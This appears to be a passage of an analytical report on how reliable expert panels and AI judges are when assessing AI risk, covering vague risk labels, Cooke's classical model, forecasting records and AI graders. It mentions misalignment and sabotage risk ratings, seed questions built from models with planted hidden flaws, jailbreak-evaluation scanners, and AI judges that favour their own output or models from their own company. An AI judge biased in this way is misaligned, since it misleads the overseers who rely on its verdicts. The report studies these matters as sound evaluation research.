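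Defining the words helps less than one might hope. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "unlikely" for a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood sentences that used such terms. People tended to choose probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numerical range next to the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

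AI safety reports often use risk terms without numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Misalignment* here means a model acting in ways that a reasonable, fully informed person would find clearly objectionable.

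A reader can infer that Anthropic had become less willing to describe the risk in the most reassuring terms, but not whether its best guess of the risk had changed, or by how much. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and said it made the change because it was more uncertain.

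However, greater uncertainty can mean a higher risk. Suppose a company is sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, but then decides there is a 90% chance that this figure is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is 5%. The most likely figure is still 0.1%, but the overall chance of a catastrophe is now 0.59%, nearly six times as high.

Assessed risk can also rise without a change in label. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Evaluators can later revise a rating. Mowshowitz notes that the August report also moved a February rating from "very low" to "low".

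Comparing labels from different assessors is even harder. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium" for the misalignment risk that Anthropic calls "low". They may disagree about the danger, or they may use the words differently. In its October 2025 review, METR called the risk of catastrophic sabotage "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later passage about Anthropic's internal use of the model. Anyone who measured agreement by matching labels could count those two labels as a disagreement.

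Panels should therefore define the harm and give a numerical range and time period whenever they use a risk term. Even rough numbers would let readers tell whether two experts who both chose "low" were on the same side of the developer's limit for release.

### Do tight rubrics just measure easier things?

Critics can object that a detailed rubric makes experts agree by giving them an easier question. The four-point scale for safeguards is open to this objection, since counting answers to ten questions is much easier than judging whether a determined attacker would succeed. Developers may make the problem worse by preparing for the test, because a model that refuses all ten questions might still answer others.

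The reply is that a vague question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the hard one. Whether the easier question is worth asking depends on how much validity the panel gives up for the extra reliability. An average score's correlation with actual safety is:

correlation with safety = v · √R

Here R is the panel's reliability, as before, and v is the correlation its scores would have with safety if they had no random error. Suppose a detailed rubric gives a panel a reliability of 0.90, but v is only 0.7. The panel's scores then have a correlation of 0.66 with safety. A vague question with a reliability of 0.56, as in the earlier example of three experts, would do better only if its v were above about 0.89.

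Nobody knows these values for AI safety panels, so the objection can't be dismissed. It is strongest when the rubric leaves out whatever would cause the disaster. But experts who share a blind spot will also miss that danger when they answer a vague question, and their disagreements about everything else will add noise.

A sensible compromise is to use the detailed rubric and then ask each expert for an overall verdict with reasons, much as the Israeli Army combined separate scores with a later intuitive judgment. If an expert gives a system top marks on every criterion but would still block its release, the organisers should find out why, since the expert may be wrong or the rubric may be missing a criterion.

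## Should experts with a better record count for more?

Organisers can test experts with *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't, and then give more weight to the experts who do well. Panels have plenty of room to improve, since Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies stated their uncertainty accurately.

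### How Cooke's classical model works

The best-known method of this kind is the risk analyst Roger Cooke's *classical model*, which researchers have used to study volcanoes, melting ice sheets and food-borne disease. For each seed question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For example, an expert estimating the percentage of tasks a model completed in an unpublished hacking test might answer 20, 40 and 60.

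The organisers then count where the true answers fell. Suppose an expert has answered ten seed questions.

| Position of the true answer | Expected share | This expert's share |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 0.3 |

This comparison tests *probability calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. The gap between the two sets of shares is their *relative information*, where s is the expert's share and p is the expected one:

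relative information = sum of s · ln(s/p) = 0.53

test statistic = 2 × number of seeds × relative information = 2 × 10 × 0.53 = 10.6

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 10.6, which is about 0.014. If the expert's ranges were right and the seed questions were unrelated, a mismatch at least this large would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. This figure is approximate because there are only ten seed questions. The expert is overconfident, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

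An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers find the smallest interval that contains the true answer and every expert's values, and extend it by 10% at each end. The information score is then:

information = sum of p · ln(p/r)

where r is the fraction of the interval between neighbouring values. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, the answers 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, while the wider answers 20, 50 and 80 score only 0.23. The organisers average these scores over all the seeds.

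An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose the overconfident expert has an information score of 1.15. A more cautious colleague has an information score of 0.23 and a calibration score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten seeds. The product is 0.016 for the overconfident expert and 0.19 for the colleague, so the colleague gets 92% of the weight if both pass the cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the organisers try different values, score the combined panel on the seeds each time as if it were another expert, and keep the value that gives the panel the best score.

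Calibration usually matters far more than information because calibration scores vary so much. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. In 12 of them, the most common version of the weighted panel had exactly the same scores as its best expert, which suggests that one person had all the weight. An organisation that recruited a panel to get several points of view might not want to rely on one person.

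### Do the weights work on new questions?

Organisers seldom learn the answers to their main questions, so they can't easily check whether weighting the experts helped. Early comparisons scored the weighted panel on the same seed questions that had set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this doesn't show how the panel would do on other questions, and that judging the model by its own scoring formula may favour it.

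Colson and Cooke (2017) addressed the first objection in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seeds, scored the panel on the rest, and averaged the results over all such splits. The weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of 0.001 if neither method were better. Its combined score was typically 1.44 times as high, compared with 3.36 times when the same seeds were used for both weighting and scoring.

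The weighted panels' whole advantage came from their narrower ranges. They were about twice as informative as the equally weighted panels, but their calibration scores were about 75% as high. This may be a bad trade for a safety panel, since too narrow a range can leave out the severe outcomes it most needs to consider.

The test also had little power to detect overconfidence, because many of the studies had ten seeds, which left only two for testing. Colson and Cooke point out that this affects both methods equally, but if the test can barely distinguish good calibration from bad, the comparison mostly favors narrow ranges. When they used half of the seeds for testing, the weighted panel won in 22 studies, which is weaker evidence (p = 0.04).

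Earlier tests had mixed results. Robert Clemen found that weighting experts by their record did better than weighting them equally in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two other researchers found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40. These tests left out one seed question at a time. Cooke argues that this is biased against weighting, because removing a question takes weight away from the experts who answered it well.

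The most convincing result is from Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, who tried every split of the seed questions in 62 studies. The weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same few questions many times, so their number adds little evidence, but the measure doesn't depend on Cooke's formula. Weighting probably helps when there are enough seed questions and they closely resemble the main questions.

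### How many seeds are enough?

With ten seed questions, a single answer can change the weights a great deal. If one of the three true answers above the overconfident expert's range had fallen just inside it, the expert's calibration score would have risen from 0.014 to 0.10, and their share of the weight from 8% to 38%.

More seed questions make the weights steadier but take up more of the experts' time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) says organisers need to consider this trade-off. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models, which can answer many questions without tiring. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty.

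Extra seeds also make the weights more extreme. With the same four shares on 20 seeds, the overconfident expert's calibration score would be about 0.0001 instead of 0.014. The score would fall because more seeds give stronger evidence of the same overconfidence, and the model bases its weights on the strength of that evidence.

The formula assumes that the seeds are unrelated, which they often aren't. In Calleo's simulations with related seeds, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Calleo also estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds in three real studies contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the overconfident expert's ten seeds contained only as much information as six independent ones, the calibration score would be about 0.09. This is a serious problem for AI because a single mistake, such as underestimating how fast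 models will improve, can make an expert's answers too low on ten different benchmarks.

Critics also say that Cooke's score is not a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that experts may not get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Colson and Cooke reply that the weights are proper in the long run, but a panel with ten seed questions has far too few for that to apply.

### How well have people predicted AI progress?

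Organisers could also choose experts by their forecasting records. *Superforecasters* are people with exceptional results in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Choosing them is an extreme form of performance weighting, since the Good Judgment Project in effect gave no weight to 98% of its participants.

Their skill has not carried over well to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The answers to 38 of its 172 questions are now known, including four on AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

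| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on AI, although both groups underestimated its progress. But the four AI results all reflect the same rapid progress, so they are much weaker evidence of the experts' greater skill than four unrelated results would be. Across the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change.

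Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these prize problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, which AI agents had found. That summer, top forecasters had given this a 5% chance of happening by the end of the year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

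So many misses in the same direction suggest a shared bias, though a single surprise wouldn't prove that a 5% forecast was unreasonable. Giving more weight to the better forecasters can reduce that bias but can't remove it. In the 2022 tournament, using only the experts' forecasts and ignoring the superforecasters' would still have given the AI results an average probability of only 24.6%.

Some one-year forecasts have been more accurate. The research group Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They predicted 62% on a hacking test, but the result was 82%.

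The same survey covered OpenAI's own risk ratings, which are closer to what a safety panel judges. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without specialist training. However, the question was about how OpenAI would classify its model, which is not quite the same as how dangerous the model was.

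The experts' lead over superforecasters may not last either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in April and May on the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would take. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the experts by 2030. An organiser who set weights using results from 2022 would have favoured the experts, but there was little reason to favour them on the 2026 questions.

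Experts with a good record may also have a conflict of interest. Todd finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress, while almost everyone else expected progress to be slower than it was. If a safety panel chose its members by that record alone, it would give a lot of influence to people who profit when a model is released.

### Seed questions for AI safety panels

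Seed questions work best when they resemble the main questions. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts predicting future food prices answered seed questions about past price changes. AI safety panels could use several kinds of seed questions.

| Possible seed question | Source of the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What share of novices finished a laboratory task with the model's help? | An unpublished trial | Trials are slow and expensive |
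| What did the model score on a new hacking test? | Evaluation results that the developer has withheld | Scores on different tests tend to rise together |
| How many serious incidents did a search of past transcripts find? | The developer's internal records | The search may have missed some |
| Does this model have a particular hidden flaw? | Researchers who planted flaws in some models and not in others | Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones |

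Seed questions about the trial results would probably work best for a panel on biological weapons, because the trials measure the same kind of help the panel has to judge. An expert who works for the developer might already have seen the results, though, so the organisers would need to check who had access.

Planted flaws could test whether experts can find a danger, not only whether they can predict a score. But whether a model has a planted flaw is a yes-or-no question, so Cooke's three values don't apply, and organisers would need another measure, such as average squared error. They would also need many models. If one expert's average squared error were really 0.05 lower than another's, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.2 across models, it would take about 64 models for the difference to be twice its standard error.

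Few people have the right background to write or answer such questions. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that experts who know both a risk domain and AI development are rare. Existing forecasting benchmarks could provide a method, but they don't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

Without seed questions, organisers can only compare experts with one another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* measures how closely each expert followed the panel's consensus, but acknowledges that all of them might be far from the truth. Giving more weight to experts near the consensus would penalise a lone expert who was right. It is safer to look for slips. One expert in that study gave the same estimate for tasks of very different difficulty, and another seems to have overlooked the baseline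 figure. Organisers could ask such experts whether they meant their estimates.

### Does skill carry over to rare catastrophes?

Skill at predicting trial results should carry over in part to estimating harm. An expert whose ranges for trial results are much too narrow may well make the same mistake when estimating harm. Someone who can predict how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory also knows something about one step towards a biological attack. But that skill is weak evidence that they can predict whether anyone would attempt an attack or whether the authorities would stop it.

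An expert's record on rare events also takes a very long time to build up. Suppose two experts judge 100 unrelated possible events, and one gives each a 0.1% chance while the other gives each a 1% chance. If none of the events happens, the lower estimate looks better, but not by much. The chance of seeing no events is 90% if the lower estimate is right and 37% if the higher one is. It would take more than 300 such events, none of which happened, to favour the lower estimate by a factor of 20.

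Good results on ordinary questions can't fill this gap. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that an October 2026 study of about a million questions found collective forecasts generally well calibrated across 12 domains but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

The 2022 tournament offers the most direct evidence on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how likely they thought various long-term catastrophes were. Nobody knows which long-term estimates are right, so this doesn't show that accuracy is useless for judging such risks. Accuracy was also measured on only 38 questions, and most participants did about equally well on them. But if accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold similar views about catastrophe,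 giving more weight to the accurate ones will barely change the panel's estimate.

A safety panel could therefore use performance weights for the steps it can test, such as how much a model helps a novice, and equal weights for the rest. Even for the testable steps, Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights may be the better choice if performance weights don't outperform them on seed questions held back for testing.

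## Can AI judges replace or join human experts?

Second panels, seed questions and repeat ratings all take time from experts who are already scarce. Language models are much cheaper, and many researchers already use them as graders. An *AI judge* is a language model that assesses something, usually with a rubric, and returns a score or verdict. It can grade thousands of transcripts in the time an expert needs for a few. It also starts each session with no memory of the last one, so organisers can give it the same case twice to measure occasion noise, which is hard to do with people.

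### How repeatable are AI judges?

In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) assessed 30 publicly available AI agents, programs that use a language model and tools to carry out tasks. Panels of three AI judges read a selection of each agent's code and documentation. The judges rated 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent needs approval before it takes a consequential action, on a scale from 0 to 3. They could decline to rate a capability if they hadn't seen enough evidence. Fixed rules turned each panel's median ratings into an overall level, and new panels then repeated the assessment.

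| | Same material | Same material, with tighter limits on file access | Mostly different material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents compared | 8 | 30 | 22 |
| Ratings that changed, including to or from "no rating" | 13.2% | 13.8% | 25.1% |
| Changes among capabilities that both panels rated | 9.9% | 9.1% | 15.9% |
| Overall levels that stayed the same | 8 of 8 | 27 of 30 | 11 of 22 |

The 13.2% is a nearly pure measure of occasion noise, because the judges came from the same model family and had the same evidence both times. When both panels rated a capability, their ratings never differed by more than one point.

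Using three judges instead of one helped only a little. Two judges on the same original panel gave different ratings 11.8% of the time, compared with 9.1% for two whole panels. This makes sense if most differences involve borderline cases, because when each judge is equally likely to give a 1 or a 2, so is the median of three such judges.

The stable levels are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. Nobody ran the agents, and the rules capped any agent without evidence from runs at level 2, so only three levels were possible. The sample was also only eight agents, so the true share of levels that would change on a rerun could be as high as 37%.

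The safety ratings depended more on which files the judges read than on which panel read them. The judges typically saw 11 files per agent, although the typical agent had more than 130. When the researchers prioritised different files for nine of the agents, 23 of 54 ratings changed, compared with 6 of 54 when two panels read the same files. Whoever selects the files can therefore strongly influence the ratings, and the same may well be true of human panels.

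When three copies of one model agree, it is like one expert giving the same answer on three different days. The copies are equally harsh and have the same habits, so rerunning them can't reveal level noise or pattern noise. A developer can make the verdicts more repeatable by setting the model to always choose its most likely answer, but a borderline case would then just get the same verdict each time. Naik and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to repeat an assessment once the provider changes or retires the model.

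### Do their verdicts match human judgments?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, compares AI judges with 6,642 human labels of whether a chatbot's response to a harmful request was itself harmful. The researchers tested four specialised safety judges on a subset in which half the responses were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. One judge was right 45% of the time about one model's responses and 58% of the time about another's, even though the researchers had made the requests in the same way.

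Moving the pass mark didn't help here, though it would have fixed a judge that was only too harsh or too lenient. In one set of tests, a judge had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one, depending on the type of attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

These judges would probably do better in ordinary use. The researchers collected labels only for responses that another AI judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. The four judges are also older models, well behind today's best. The human labellers counted a response as harmful if the chatbot attempted to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that counted only usable instructions as harmful would therefore sometimes have been marked wrong.

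Even rare false alarms can badly distort a safety result. Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any response the attack produces. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 will almost certainly raise at least one false alarm if it reviews 10,000 harmless responses. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses before concluding that an attack worked.

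Changing the evaluator can also change the result, even when the model's responses stay the same. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) used a second evaluator to regrade responses already graded by Garak, a program that automatically tests models for weaknesses. The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and reported success rates varied by up to 33% in either direction. In one category they disagreed on 97% of responses. Grading by coin toss would produce only 50% disagreement, so the evaluators must have been using nearly opposite definitions of success.

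This is better evidence against simple rules than against AI judges. Most of Garak's own evaluators look for particular words or patterns, while the second evaluator was a language model. In one example, a keyword rule counted a refusal as a successful attack, but the language model classified it correctly. Replacing Garak's evaluators in the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. However, Erez and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with another language model, so any mistake the two models shared counted as correct. They did check that model against some human labels.

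AI judges sometimes match people. Naik and colleagues cite a study of ten labelling tasks. On some, models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but on others they agreed much less well. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, describe a study in which the best models outperformed clinicians at identifying which of 240 patient dialogues were relevant to safety. Clegg and colleagues observe that most reports of adequate performance in safety-critical work involve this kind of sorting.

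### Why do different models make the same mistakes?

Different AI judges may make the same mistakes, because many models learn from similar text, and some share a design or were built from the same earlier model. A panel of them would then correct fewer mistakes than if their mistakes were unrelated. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, asked three leading models from 2024 to rank responses by how harmful they were. On a 0-to-1 measure of overlap, the models scored 0.68 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.44 to 0.57 with human experts, while students scored 0.66 with the experts. People also judged more of the responses harmful than the models did, so a panel of these models would have been too lenient by human standards.

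*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement comes from tempting wrong answers that would fool people too. But models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better AI judges may therefore make fewer mistakes but be more likely to make the same ones.

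Shared errors weaken a panel more on some tasks than on others. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten judges that compared pairs of answers, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three models that made forecasts, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for correlated errors, those three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1.

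A panel of AI models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it. Organisers would need questions with known answers to find out which model to trust.

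Attempts to make AI judges' errors less alike have not worked well. Kohli found that using only the best judge from each of seven model families left the panel with 1.9 effective votes, slightly fewer than the full panel's 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges still shared errors when they received different styles of prompt or came from different training runs.

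An AI judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it grades. When Kim and colleagues used a judge model's answers as the answer key, wrong answers counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The judge therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones.

An AI judge may also favour its own output, even when it doesn't recognise the writing as its own. If it has a mistaken idea of what good research looks like, it will apply that idea both when it writes and when it grades. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce this preference. A developer that uses a model to help write a safety case should not use the same model to judge that case.

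### Which jobs suit an AI judge?

These studies support using AI judges for some narrow jobs, but not as a replacement for an expert panel, because none of the judges reviewed a complete safety case.

First-pass screening is the best-supported use of AI judges, because it is a sorting task and people still read whatever the judge flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are dangerous, and an AI judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. People would then read only 585 transcripts. But the judge would miss ten dangerous ones, and a random check of 500 unflagged transcripts would have about a 58% chance of finding none of them.

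Organisers could learn more by adding transcripts they know to be dangerous. If the judge caught 45 out of 50, its true detection rate would probably be between 79% and 96%, provided the added transcripts were as hard to recognise as real ones.

Clegg and colleagues suggest asking a person to review a case when several AI judges disagree. This would catch many doubtful cases but would miss errors that the judges share. For some types of harmful request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. People should therefore also review a sample of cases where the AI judges agree.

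Using a model to check human scores for slips is promising but largely untested. For example, a model could flag a plan that an expert called useless but rated 3 out of 4. The expert would decide whether to change the score, so a false alarm would do little harm. The model shouldn't suggest a score, because that could anchor the expert. Ordinary software can do some of this checking. Naik and colleagues used it to confirm that 99% of the quotations their judges relied on appeared in the agents' files, although it couldn't check whether a quotation supported the rating.

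Giving a model a vote on the panel is harder to justify. The benefit depends on how closely its errors resemble the experts'. Kohli calls mixed panels of people and models an open question. Suppose three experts' errors have a correlation of 0.4, as in the earlier example. If the model's errors were unrelated to theirs, including its score in the average would help even if its typical error were twice an expert's. If its errors also had a correlation of 0.4 with theirs, including its score would help only if its typical error were no more than about 1.2 times an expert's.

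A model should get only one vote. Three copies voting alongside three experts would have half the votes but add little more information than one copy. The organisers should publish the result with and without the model's vote, so that readers can see whether it decided the outcome.

Summarising evidence is probably the riskiest job, though it may look like the safest. Clegg and colleagues give the example of a patient who once received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug. High levels of oxygen during surgery can cause severe and often fatal lung damage in such a patient, even years later, so a summary that left out one old entry in the medical record could lead to a death. They say the only way to find an omission is to check the summary against the original by hand, which would use up much of the time saved.

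If every expert on a safety panel relied on the same model-written summary, they would all miss any fact it left out, and their agreement would look reassuring. A model could instead prepare an index showing where the safety case discusses each claim. The index might be incomplete too, but the experts would still be reading the original document.
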